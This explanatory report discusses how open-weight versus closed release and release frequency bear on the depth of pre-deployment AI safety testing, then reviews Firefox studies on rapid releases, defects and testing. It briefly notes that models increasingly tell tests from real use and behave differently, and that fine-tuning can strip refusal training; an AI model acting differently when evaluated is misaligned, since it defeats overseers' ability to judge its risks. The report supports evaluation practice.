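# Release model, release cadence and the depth of safety evaluation before AI models are deployed

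## What do release model, cadence and evaluation depth mean?

When an AI developer finishes training a model, it has to decide how other people can use it. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own computers and sell access. Most of the largest developers also test whether a new model is dangerous before they release it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. How thoroughly they test varies a good deal, and may depend on how and how often they release models. Developers have a reason to test a model more thoroughly if they plan to publish it, because they can never take it back. Those that release a new version every few weeks may have less time to test each one.

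### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, whose values are set during training. The weights and the code that runs them determine what the model produces for a given input. If anyone can download, run and modify the weights, the model is open-weight. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer's choice between these options is called its release model.

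Open-weight models are usually less open than the common label "open source" implies. Many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code, and without those nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. For safety, though, the weights matter most. Anyone who has them can train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), often cheaply, and so change how it behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce.

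Some models fall between open and closed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restriction. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API, which can also override a model's safety training. A model's level of access can also change over time. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 first, opened an API later and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gives this as an example of staged release. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model but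 cannot reverse that step.

Once people have copied a model's weights to their own machines, the developer cannot delete those copies, and if a hosting site takes the files down, anyone who kept them can post them again. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, cut off an abusive account, or withdraw the new version and return everyone to the old one (a rollback). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that risks from open-weight models spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released", and how much extra testing this justifies depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

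### What a pre-deployment evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. One kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. Another is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems look for ways to make the model do harm. A third is a human uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

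*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an example of a benchmark. It considers a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree that tries to produce a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique would probably be a major obstacle for such a group, so the test gives the model a short description of a virology experiment and asks multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong. Novices score 60%. A model that scores below that very likely lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at a real bench. A score above 60% cannot show that a model is dangerous, so more tests are needed.

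A low score clears a model only if the test measured the best it can do. A model that scores 55% when given only the question might score 75% with a better prompt and a search tool, in which case the lower score was reassuring only because the testing was lazy. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two.

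### Six measures of evaluation depth

Evaluation depth is how thorough this testing is. No single number captures it, but six measures cover most of what matters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, provides an official standard for several of them. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) The code concerns only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text.

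1. Time spent testing the final or a near-final version. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It matters which version they spend the time on. Earlier snapshots of a model are often less capable than the one that goes out, so two months on an early snapshot may reveal less than two weeks on the real thing.

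2. Risk areas covered. The Code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer might do excellent work on cyberattacks and nothing at all on the rest.

3. Elicitation effort. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do. They refine the prompts, allow more computing time per answer, permit many attempts, connect the model to software tools, or train it further on the task. The Code's minimum is that testers match what a realistic misuser could manage, and also the tools that ordinary users will have.

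4. Testing with safeguards removed. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. In the virology test a refusal would count as a wrong answer and pull the score down, although the knowledge is still in the weights. Testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. For an open-weight model this is more than a technicality, since anyone can strip the safeguards after release. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge such a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, and not by how it behaves on the day of release.

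5. Access and independence of outside testers. By the Code's definition, an independent tester has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. Access is a separate matter. Someone who can only type into a chat window learns less than someone who can also inspect the model's internal activity, its raw outputs and its written reasoning. A perfectly independent firm with three days and a chat window adds little.

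6. Whether the developer reports results in enough detail to check. McCaslin and colleagues break this down into 28 criteria. Among other things, readers should learn how many questions the test had, how its authors wrote and checked the answer key, which version of the model sat it and with which safeguards switched on, how much scores varied between runs, and how humans did on the same questions. A developer earns full, half or no credit on each.

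These six measures cannot sensibly be combined into one score. A developer with broad coverage and weak elicitation has a different problem from one with excellent elicitation in a single area, and an average would hide that difference. Reporting also differs in kind from the other five measures, because a developer could test very well and publish nothing about it.

### Tests run and tests reported

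That last possibility causes practical problems because outsiders seldom see the testing itself. They mostly have the model card, a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its purpose, performance and testing. (Some developers call a longer one a system card.) A model card can make the evaluation look deeper or shallower than it was.

A developer may run a test and not report it, sometimes for good reason. Full details of a biological test could help someone do harm, and other details are trade secrets. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations ready for the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary with sensitive material removed, and sometimes not even that. A developer could therefore follow the Code fully and still look careless to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation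 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "Not Mentioned" for five of eight companies, which shows a gap in their published reporting but not what their testers did. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework didn't promise to publish one. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta skipped the assessment or did one and didn't publish it.

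A full report also doesn't mean that the evaluation was deep. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as readers have enough information to spot the flaws. Selective reporting is worse because it withholds that information. If a developer publishes only the scores of a version with its safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them. Other reports describe specific methods but are vague about where they were used. According to the same Future of Life Institute comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned custom training and specialised prompting "where relevant" without specifying which evaluations used them.

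Model cards are therefore better evidence that a test happened than that it did not. A specific statement, such as that a named outside group spent three weeks testing the final version, is fairly strong evidence because the group could contradict it. If a card doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that the test wasn't done, though it still counts for something, because a developer with expensive and reassuring results has an obvious motive to publish them. That motive is stronger for a company that sells to cautious corporate customers or expects questions from regulators than for one that gives its weights away. Reviews of published documentation will therefore reflect differences in the motive to publish as well as any differences in testing.

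### Two questions, and several possible causes

Whether open-weight and closed developers test differently is a separate question from whether frequent releases reduce testing, because a closed developer can release every month and an open-weight developer once a year. Studying the effect of release model means comparing different developers, or two models from one developer. For release cadence, meaning how often a developer releases a new version, comparing one developer's quick and slow periods is more informative.

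Cadence also doesn't determine how long a company tests each version. A company with monthly releases could test each version for two months if separate teams worked on overlapping versions, and a company with yearly releases could leave all its testing to the final week. A shorter test of a minor update isn't necessarily shallower, either. The Code allows developers to reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, which seems reasonable when little has changed. This becomes a problem if many small updates each rely on the same old tests and the model becomes very different from the version that testers examined.

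Even if open-weight developers tested less than closed developers, that would not show that publishing weights was the cause, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

Company size can also affect the depth of evaluation. Specialist staff and computing time cost money, and a start-up has less of both whether or not it publishes its weights. To allow for this, the Code's opening principles, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, provide for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply.

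A developer's country may also affect how deeply it evaluates its models, and many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. Those rules applied to both open and closed models. A difference in evaluation depth between Chinese open-weight developers and American closed ones could therefore be due to regulation rather than release model.

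Capability also matters, because a model that cannot do much harm needs less testing. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were somewhat less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for open-weight models well below the frontier. They argue from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, which is small if a stronger model is already available. They concede that small additions can build up over successive releases. On this view, lighter testing of a weaker open-weight model could be proportionate rather than careless.

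Testing might even determine the release model, rather than the reverse. A developer whose tests find something alarming may decide not to release the weights.

The cleanest comparison would be within a single company that releases both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI sells closed models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. Comparing its tests of the two kinds holds company size and country fixed, but not capability, and one company is a small sample. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. While a developer speeds up its releases, its models also grow more capable and the law changes, so any of the three could explain a change in its testing.

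## Did faster releases leave more defects in software?

Software companies began to shorten their release cycles well before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to study the effects. As with AI models, the worry was that testers with less time before each release might miss more faults, which users would then discover (post-release defects). In general, faster releases have not clearly left more defects in software, although developers on a fast schedule may put off fixing more of the known ones.

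Most of the evidence comes from one product, the web browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, used to release a major version roughly once a year. In March 2011 it switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Mozilla's source code, bug reports and crash reports are public, so researchers could count faults that most companies keep private.

### Firefox before and after the switch

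*Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) extended a 2012 study by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* The later paper compared versions from the two years around Firefox's switch to six-week releases. The long-cycle group included Firefox 3.6 and 4 and their 23 minor versions (small updates that mostly fixed bugs). The six-week group included Firefox 5 to 9 and six minor versions.

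Mozilla could release a new version every six weeks only because it had several in testing at the same time. Each version took at least 18 weeks to reach the public, because new code spent six weeks in each of three test channels, first Nightly, then Aurora, then Beta. The audience grew about tenfold at each step, from an estimated 100,000 people on Nightly to more than 100 million on the public release.

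When Firefox crashes, it can send Mozilla a report that gives the date, the version and how long the program had been running. Khomh and colleagues downloaded 479 gigabytes of data from these reports. Mozilla's testers group similar crashes and file a bug report for the most common ones, so the researchers could also trace bugs to versions. If several versions crashed in the same way, they assigned the bug to the oldest. Their main results were:

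| Measure | Long-cycle versions | Six-week versions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-related bugs reported after release, per day | Similar | Similar | No |
| Crashes per day (median for each version) | About 10,000 to 200,000 | About 50,000 or 125,000 | No |
| Running time before a crash (median) | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | Yes |
| Time to fix a bug found after release (median) | 16 days | 6 days | Yes |
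| Share of bugs found after release that developers fixed | At least half in almost every version | Under half in every version | Yes |

### What the Firefox figures capture and miss

The first measure, bugs reported after release, is the closest to measuring whether faster releases left more defects. The researchers divided each version's bug count by the number of days until the next version, major or minor, because a version used for longer collects more reports. This is reasonable for someone who always runs the latest version, since that person cares how many bugs turn up in a year and not which version they came from.

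However, the count includes only bugs that made Firefox crash, so it omits faults such as displaying a page wrongly or leaking a password if the browser kept running. The sample was small, with 25 long-cycle versions and 11 six-week ones, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Firefox 9 came out on 20 December 2011 and the crash data end that month, so users had very little time to find its bugs.

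The two groups may have had similar results because a shorter cycle leaves developers less time to introduce bugs as well as less time to find them. Khomh and colleagues found that a six-week major version contained about as much new code as one of the old minor updates.

The number of crashes per day is harder to interpret because it depends on how many people were running each version, and the researchers did not divide by the number of users. A fall in crashes could mean that the browser had improved or that people had stopped using it.

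Running time before a crash is the one result that clearly looks bad for the six-week schedule. The median was six minutes for six-week versions and eleven for long-cycle versions. Khomh and colleagues took this to mean that the newer bugs were more annoying, but the measure covers only sessions that ended in a crash. If a browser crashes ten times a day, five times within minutes of starting and five times after hours of use, fixing all the late crashes would halve the number of crashes but also sharply reduce the median running time before a crash.

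One of Mozilla's quality-assurance engineers told the researchers that the drop in running time before a crash probably came from changes that merely coincided with the new schedule. After Firefox 4, the company had started several big projects, including ones to reduce memory use and crashes. Memory problems often build up over a long session, so fixing them would remove late crashes in particular. A second engineer suspected the schedule itself, or at least the way of working that came with it. Mozilla was now developing about 30 branches of the code in parallel, and bugs appeared when developers merged them.

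The median fix time of six days is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the bugs that developers fixed, and they fixed a smaller share than before. One of the engineers was not surprised, saying that the harder bugs now "get pushed out to later releases". Leaving those bugs out would shorten the typical fix time even if nobody worked faster.

The study's dates add to this problem. When the crash data ended, Firefox 3.6 was almost two years old and Firefox 5 was six months old. A bug that took eight months to fix could count as a slow fix for Firefox 3.6, but could only count as unfixed for Firefox 5. That alone would make it look as if bugs in the six-week versions were fixed faster but a smaller share of them were fixed.

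There were other signs that developers struggled to keep up. During testing, the mean number of crash-related bugs reported per day rose from 2.6 to 10.7. The median hardly changed, from 1.6 to 1.8, so the increase came from occasional surges in reports. In August 2011 Firefox had about 2,600 bugs that nobody had touched since the release of Firefox 4 five months earlier. Souza and colleagues, in work that da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues review, found that the number of reopened bugs, which developers had marked as fixed and then had to return to, rose by 7% after the switch. They also found that developers withdrew more changes after adding them, but noted that this had been uncommon at Mozilla before, so the increase may reflect a new habit rather than worse code.

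### Did users get fixes sooner?

A bug fix helps users only once they have the version that contains it. In *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, da Costa and colleagues measured the delay between fix and release, using a much longer record than the crash studies had. They studied 72,114 addressed bug reports and feature requests for Firefox 1.0 to 27, from 2004 to 2014. For each one, they measured the time until someone took it on, then the time until a developer finished the work, and then the time until the result reached the public.

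Developers took on bug reports and fixed them slightly faster under the six-week schedule. The median time until someone took on a report fell from 18 days to 11, and the time to fix it fell from 9 days to 6. The drop in fixing time is far smaller than in the crash studies (16 days to 6), as one would expect if the dates had exaggerated the earlier result. However, the crash studies left out bugs that didn't cause crashes, so the comparison isn't exact.

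The median wait between finishing a fix and releasing it nearly doubled, from 54 days to 104. The total time from filing a report to releasing its fix differed negligibly between the two schedules.

Fixes arrived later under the faster release schedule partly because Mozilla had already been putting out many minor updates between its yearly versions. If these updates count as releases, a new one came out about every 40 days before the switch to a six-week schedule and every 42 days after it. Fixes in the old minor updates took only 25 days to reach users. The six-week schedule did deliver fixes faster than the old major versions alone. The switch changed how often users received new features far more than how often they received updates.

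The test channels account for most of the remaining wait. A fix that arrives halfway through a six-week Nightly period spends three more weeks there, then six in Aurora and six in Beta. The total is 105 days, almost exactly the median that da Costa and colleagues found. So the typical fix waited longer because it was available to testers for longer. The waits also became more predictable, typically differing from the median by 17 days instead of 64.

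The researchers also surveyed 37 developers, 25 from Firefox and the rest from the Eclipse and ArgoUML projects. Only 5% of the people they contacted replied, so the answers are more useful as explanations than as a measure of opinion. The most common reason developers gave for adopting fast releases was that users would get improvements sooner. When the researchers showed Firefox developers the result about longer waits, 14 responded. Six agreed with it and five disagreed.

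One who agreed said that missing a release was no longer "a big deal", so developers held features back until they were properly finished. Under the old schedule, a feature that missed a release might wait more than a year for the next one, so developers had a strong reason to rush it in at the last moment. Long release cycles may create similar deadline pressure for AI models, since a company with one big launch a year may find it harder to postpone than a company with another launch next month.

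### Security flaws in two editions of Firefox

Crash figures are a poor measure of security because attackers can exploit many flaws without crashing the browser. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) compared reported vulnerabilities in Firefox versions released every six weeks with those in its extended-support edition. Mozilla offers this edition to companies and schools that cannot keep up with constant upgrades. It stays on one version for about a year and receives patches but few new features.

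This comparison is better in one respect than comparing Firefox before and after 2011. Both editions come from the same company and codebase, and people use them at the same time, so a change in staff or tools could not easily explain a difference between them. The six-week versions did not have a higher rate of vulnerabilities. Clark and colleagues also found that attackers needed time to exploit unfamiliar new code, so frequent change may have offered some protection.

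The comparison cannot show whether longer testing before release, such as a year, would have caught more flaws. Firefox 10, the first extended-support version, was also an ordinary six-week release that had passed through the same test channels. After release, one edition kept receiving new features while the other mostly did not. The result suggests that adding features every six weeks did not make Firefox less secure than leaving it alone.

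Counts of reported vulnerabilities also depend on how hard people look. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs that the company had found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The number rose because Mozilla had a better tool for finding flaws that were already there. A low count in 2014 could likewise mean either that the code was sound or that nobody had looked closely enough.

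### Did the schedule cause the differences?

Studying one project before and after it switches to faster releases avoids some of the problems of comparing different projects. Earlier researchers had compared Firefox, while it was still on long cycles, with Chrome, which already released quickly, and found that Firefox fixed bugs a median of 16 days faster. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two browsers had different teams and ways of working. Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox before and after its own switch and found that it fixed bugs faster on the shorter cycles.

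But Firefox also changed in other ways around 2011. The 2012 study treated the people working on Firefox as largely constant, but its extended version found that the average number of developers who changed the code each month had risen from 145 to 227. Mozilla was also automating its release process, reorganising how developers merged their work, running its memory and crash projects, and starting work on a phone operating system. An engineer described Firefox 4 as "a crisis time". If the old schedule was at its worst just before Mozilla abandoned it, almost any replacement might have looked good by comparison.

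Firefox's users also changed. Some were leaving for Chrome. Those who stayed moved to new versions faster than before, but almost 20% remained on an old version for a very long time. Many of these were companies that lacked time to check each release against their own systems. The people whose Firefox 8 crashed were therefore not a random sample of those whose Firefox 3.6 had crashed. They may have had newer computers, different add-ons or more patience with faults, any of which could affect how many crashes and bugs they reported.

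Khomh and colleagues tested some rival explanations. In a statistical model of crashes and bugs, the length of the release cycle and the development time explained more of the variation than code size, code complexity or the number of files in each change, so they concluded that the release schedule mattered most. That rules out a few simple alternatives, such as Firefox having become a more complicated program, but not the memory project, the new automation or the changing users, because the model included no measure of them.

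The Firefox evidence therefore makes a large rise in defects unlikely, but it cannot show that shortening a release cycle is harmless by itself, because Mozilla also spent heavily on ways to cope with the change. One of its engineers said that rapid release would not have been possible without the 25,000 people then using Nightly and the 1.2 million using Beta. (Mozilla's 2011 estimates were much higher.) The engineer advised small projects to consider whether they could get enough testing in a short cycle.

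An AI developer can copy only part of this. A large group of early users will find many ordinary faults in a model, such as wrong answers or broken tools. But someone who discovers a dangerous ability, such as helping with a weapon, may not report it, and no automatic crash report will alert the developer. The Firefox studies are therefore more informative about everyday reliability than about the severe risks that pre-deployment evaluations are meant to detect.

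### Evidence from a bank and a software company

In *Releasing Fast and Slow*, Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019) studied ING, a large Dutch bank that writes much of its own software. They compared teams within the bank at the same time, rather than one product before and after a switch to faster releases. They classed 433 teams that released at least every three weeks as fast and 178 others as slow. They surveyed 461 employees and analysed code from the 190 teams that ran a standard quality-checking tool on every release.

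The fast releases had more automated test coverage, fewer problems flagged by the tool and code that was less complex on average. They were late more often than slow releases, but by fewer days. Developers thought that short cycles made code easier to review and kept attention on what users would notice, but some said that deadline pressure led to poor design choices that they would have to fix later.

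These results suggest that teams can release quickly and still work carefully, but the researchers had no access to data on how many defects reached customers. The teams also weren't assigned a release speed at random. ING wanted all of them to release quickly, and Kula and colleagues suggest that some could not because of the nature of their software or their customers' strict security requirements. If the slow teams had the harder programs, their code would probably look more complex at any release speed.

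AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code that developers produce. In a newer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people normally review before anyone adds them to the product.

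Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimated that developers' own use of AI had raised output by about half, but could not tell how much of the remaining increase was also due to AI. The average change grew larger, so developers had not reached the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Human review did not keep pace. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell proportionally more, from about 39% to 21%. AI review replaced much of the lost human review, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

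Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard these results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, which seems fair. The results are weaker evidence that quality was maintained, for a few reasons.

A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. Fewer people were reading the code, so they may have noticed fewer problems. The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer also grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

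If the share of bad changes stays constant while output grows, the total number of bad changes still rises. Reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times. Customers and the people who have to deal with the failures experience the total. Likewise, if a developer releases twice as often and each release is as safe as before, the number of faulty releases per year doubles.

The study shows how a company under pressure to speed up can meet its target while people check less of the work, with no visible effect on the usual measures of quality. It is not direct evidence about release cadence, because a company could write twice as much code and still release it once a year.

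### The cost of a slow release

Delaying a release also delays the repairs it contains, which can leave users open to attack. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so outsiders may see a security fix before users receive it. An attacker can study the change, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of skill and time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 report that AI can now turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the update reaches users.

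The danger therefore depends on the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which is not the same as the time between releases. Under the six-week schedule, the typical fix of any kind took longer to reach users than before. Mozilla can avoid that delay for critical security problems by sending an unscheduled update. However, *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), a study of urgent Firefox patches, points out that such patches can upset the balance between new work and quality and so introduce faults.

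Delaying a release for more testing is worthwhile when the testing is likely to catch something worse than the flaw that stays unfixed in the meantime. A few weeks' delay does little harm if the release adds a feature nobody needs yet, but it may do great harm if the release fixes a flaw attackers can already see. The same distinction applies to AI models, since a new version may bring new abilities, better safeguards or both. A developer that discovers a way around its model's safeguards has good reason to release a correction quickly, although with an open-weight model this won't replace the copies people already have.

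## How did faster releases change the way software was tested?

According to Mozilla's test records, far fewer people ran a much shorter list of manual tests after Firefox switched to six-week releases, and they repeated each test more often. The crash studies counted the faults that reached users, so they are little help in judging how testers coped with the new schedule.

### Firefox's manual tests

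Until mid-2012 Mozilla organised its manual testing through an online database called Litmus. Volunteers and staff could pick a test, follow its written instructions and record whether Firefox had worked properly. In one test, they visited two websites, clicked Back twice, clicked Forward twice and checked that the right pages appeared. The tests were mainly meant to catch regressions, which are faults in something that used to work.

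Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, analysed these records from June 2006 to June 2012. Their paper extends a 2013 conference paper of the same title by Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues. The records cover 312,502 runs of 1,547 different tests by 6,058 people. About 10% of the tests were automated. Five major versions of Firefox followed the old schedule and nine followed the six-week one.

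The researchers counted every test version and minor update as a release, and by that count the median gap between releases fell from 26 days to 7. (Da Costa and colleagues found almost no change in the gap because they left out test versions.) To compare releases fairly, the researchers divided most of their counts by the number of days since the previous release.

| Median for each release | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
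|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests per day | 10.7 | 14.0 (not a significant difference) |
| Testers per day | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Operating systems tested per day | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| Builds (compiled copies of Firefox) tested per day | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Daily figures can mislead when testers do something once per release. The number of operating systems tested per day rose almost fivefold, but mostly because releases came closer together. Multiplying the daily figure by the typical gap between releases gives about seven operating systems for an old release and nine for a new one. Over the whole life of a major version, the number fell from between 12 and 17 to about 9, partly because testers had worked on an old version for up to two years, during which new operating systems came out. Mozilla had also begun to rotate operating systems, testing Windows 7 with one beta and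 Windows XP with another.

The same multiplication gives roughly 280 different tests for an old release and 100 for a new one. The totals for major versions fell further. Testers ran almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, 270 on Firefox 5 and 100 on Firefox 12.

The share of manual test runs in Litmus that covered languages other than American English fell from 9% to 1%. But a Mozilla quality-assurance engineer told the researchers that the company had moved all its language tests to automated systems and now covered more than before.

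### Who ran the tests

The old versions of Firefox had 6,010 different testers in total, and the six-week versions had 105. The old versions span more years, but that can't explain a gap this large. Firefox 4 alone had about 1,900 testers, while Firefox 10, the most heavily tested of the six-week versions, had 34. The median tester's workload rose from 35 test runs a day to 120.

Mozilla made up for the lost volunteers by nearly doubling its team of contractors, while its core team stayed about the same size. It could bring in contractors faster than permanent staff. Contractors can work through a list of tests reliably, but a few dozen of them cannot match the variety of computers and habits that thousands of volunteers bring. The engineer called this the weakest point of the new system. Mozilla often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters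 into beta testers".

Consecutive releases also shared more of their tests and testers as releases became faster. Mäntylä and colleagues measured this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two releases have exactly the same tests and 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance. The median kappa rose from 0.77 to 0.98 for tests and from 0.11 to 0.63 for testers. When the same people repeat the same tests, they are likely to keep missing the same faults.

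### Narrower or shallower?

The Firefox records clearly show that testing became narrower under the six-week schedule, with testers checking fewer things. They contain no evidence that it became shallower, which would mean testers put less effort into each thing they checked. By one rough measure, testing became deeper. Dividing the number of test runs by the number of distinct tests suggests that testers ran each test about nine times per release, up from five before.

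The engineer said that Mozilla had to "cut the fat", and described two sets of tests that it kept. One was a fixed list for areas that often broke, such as the Flash plugin. The other changed with each release and covered risky new features and anything that had recently needed an emergency fix. Mozilla gave less attention to whether old features still worked. The engineer thought the greatest strength of the new schedule was that testers could examine a few areas closely.

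However, the number of runs is a poor measure of depth. About 98% of runs in Litmus ended in a pass. Repeating the Back button test will reveal something new only if the computer, the build or the tester's behaviour differs from last time. Trying unusual combinations of features would be a deeper test, but it takes longer to set up. Before the switch, Mozilla ran basic tests every week, harder ones for each beta, and the deepest ones just before a major version. It then automated all the basic tests and many of the harder ones, but it is unclear from the engineer's account what happened to the deepest ones. Mäntylä and colleagues cite a study of a company that moved to faster releases and often had too little time in each test cycle to check qualities such as performance thoroughly. A rushed team may therefore run only its quick tests.

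Testing also moved closer to the release date. The average test run took place 36% of a cycle before release on the old schedule and 20% on the new one. With the typical gaps between releases, that is about 9 days before release on the old schedule and 1.5 days on the new one. This left less time to act on a failure, although many of these releases were betas, and another beta would soon follow. The engineer doubted that deadlines mattered more than before. The total amount of testing was also steadier on the new schedule, whereas the old one had long quiet periods between bursts.

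Narrower testing did not clearly increase the number of crash-related bugs after release (see the previous section). But Mäntylä and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the lost volunteers might have caught some of the faults that made the new versions crash sooner after starting.

### Did the schedule cause the narrowing?

Firefox was growing throughout these six years, so its testing might have changed even if its release schedule had not. The researchers checked this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together when others are held constant, on a scale from −1 to 1. They separated the effect of the new release system from the effects of the time between releases and the project's growth, using the date as a proxy for growth. They could do this because some releases on the old schedule had also followed one another quickly.

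The increase in test runs depended on the gap between releases (correlation −0.41), not on the new system itself (0.03). This makes sense if every release needs the same basic checks, however soon it follows the last one. After these adjustments, the number of different tests and the number of testers were still lower under the new system, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.22. The researchers concluded that Mozilla had changed how it tested as well as testing more often.

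I would trust the first of these results more than the second.

Adjusting for the date can remove only gradual change, such as a project that grows a little each month. Almost all the six-week releases came after the old ones, so a sudden event in 2011 would look the same as an effect of the schedule. For instance, other Mozilla projects were competing for testers around then. Litmus recorded only part of Mozilla's testing, and the researchers had no data from its main automated systems.

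### Release channels

Firefox's test channels gave Mozilla another way to find faults that did not depend on anyone following a list. Each channel had about ten times as many users as the one before. Mozilla switched off features that were not ready for Aurora and held them for a later version.

Releasing a new version to progressively larger groups exposes common faults while few people have it, and rarer faults before everyone does. If a fault affects one user in a million at random, the chance that at least one of Nightly's 100,000 users encounters it is about 10%. The chance rises to 63% among Aurora's million users, and it is almost certain that at least one of Beta's ten million will encounter it. Developers still learn of the fault only if users notice and report it, or if Firefox reports it automatically.

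Mozilla later shortened this route. Abou Khalil (2021) reports in *Understanding the Impact of Release Policies on Software Development Processes* that Aurora never brought in the user feedback Mozilla had hoped for. Mozilla dropped it in April 2017, which cut the time from the start of Nightly to public release from 18 weeks to 12. In early 2020 it shortened the release cycle from six weeks to four, which cut that time to 8 weeks. To compensate, Mozilla required new features to meet the standard for Beta before they left Nightly, and added tools that check code for likely faults when developers submit it. Overlapping versions had protected testing time when Mozilla first sped up its releases, but they protected less of it after these changes.

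### Urgent patches that skipped channels

Some changes cannot wait for the test channels. If a patch (a change to the code) fixes a frequent crash, its developer can ask to move it straight into a later channel. Mozilla calls this an uplift. The patch loses six weeks of testing for every channel it skips. *An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2019), which extends their 2017 paper *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, examines how often uplifts went wrong. Castelluccio worked at Mozilla. The study covers 7,267 requests from September 2014 to August 2016, of which 4,368 were for Aurora, 2,614 for Beta and 285 for the public release.

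A release manager who had not reviewed the code decided on each request, and the rules were stricter for channels with more users. For example, a patch for Beta should already have worked in an earlier channel. Managers normally allowed only fixes for major crashes, security flaws and faults that affected a great many users into the public release. For this channel, they took a median of about half an hour to approve a request and three days to reject one. They said they delayed rejections in case new information changed their minds.

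The researchers used later bug fixes to find the uplifts that had caused new faults. For each fix, they identified the patch that had last changed the same lines, and counted it as the cause if it was older than the bug report. By this method, 8.8% of uplifts to Aurora, 8.3% to Beta and 7.9% to the public release had caused a fault. The method misses faults that nobody reported, and it can flag a harmless patch that happened to touch the same lines. The researchers compared faulty uplifts with clean ones, not with patches that had gone through every channel, so the percentages don't show how much of the risk came from skipping channels.

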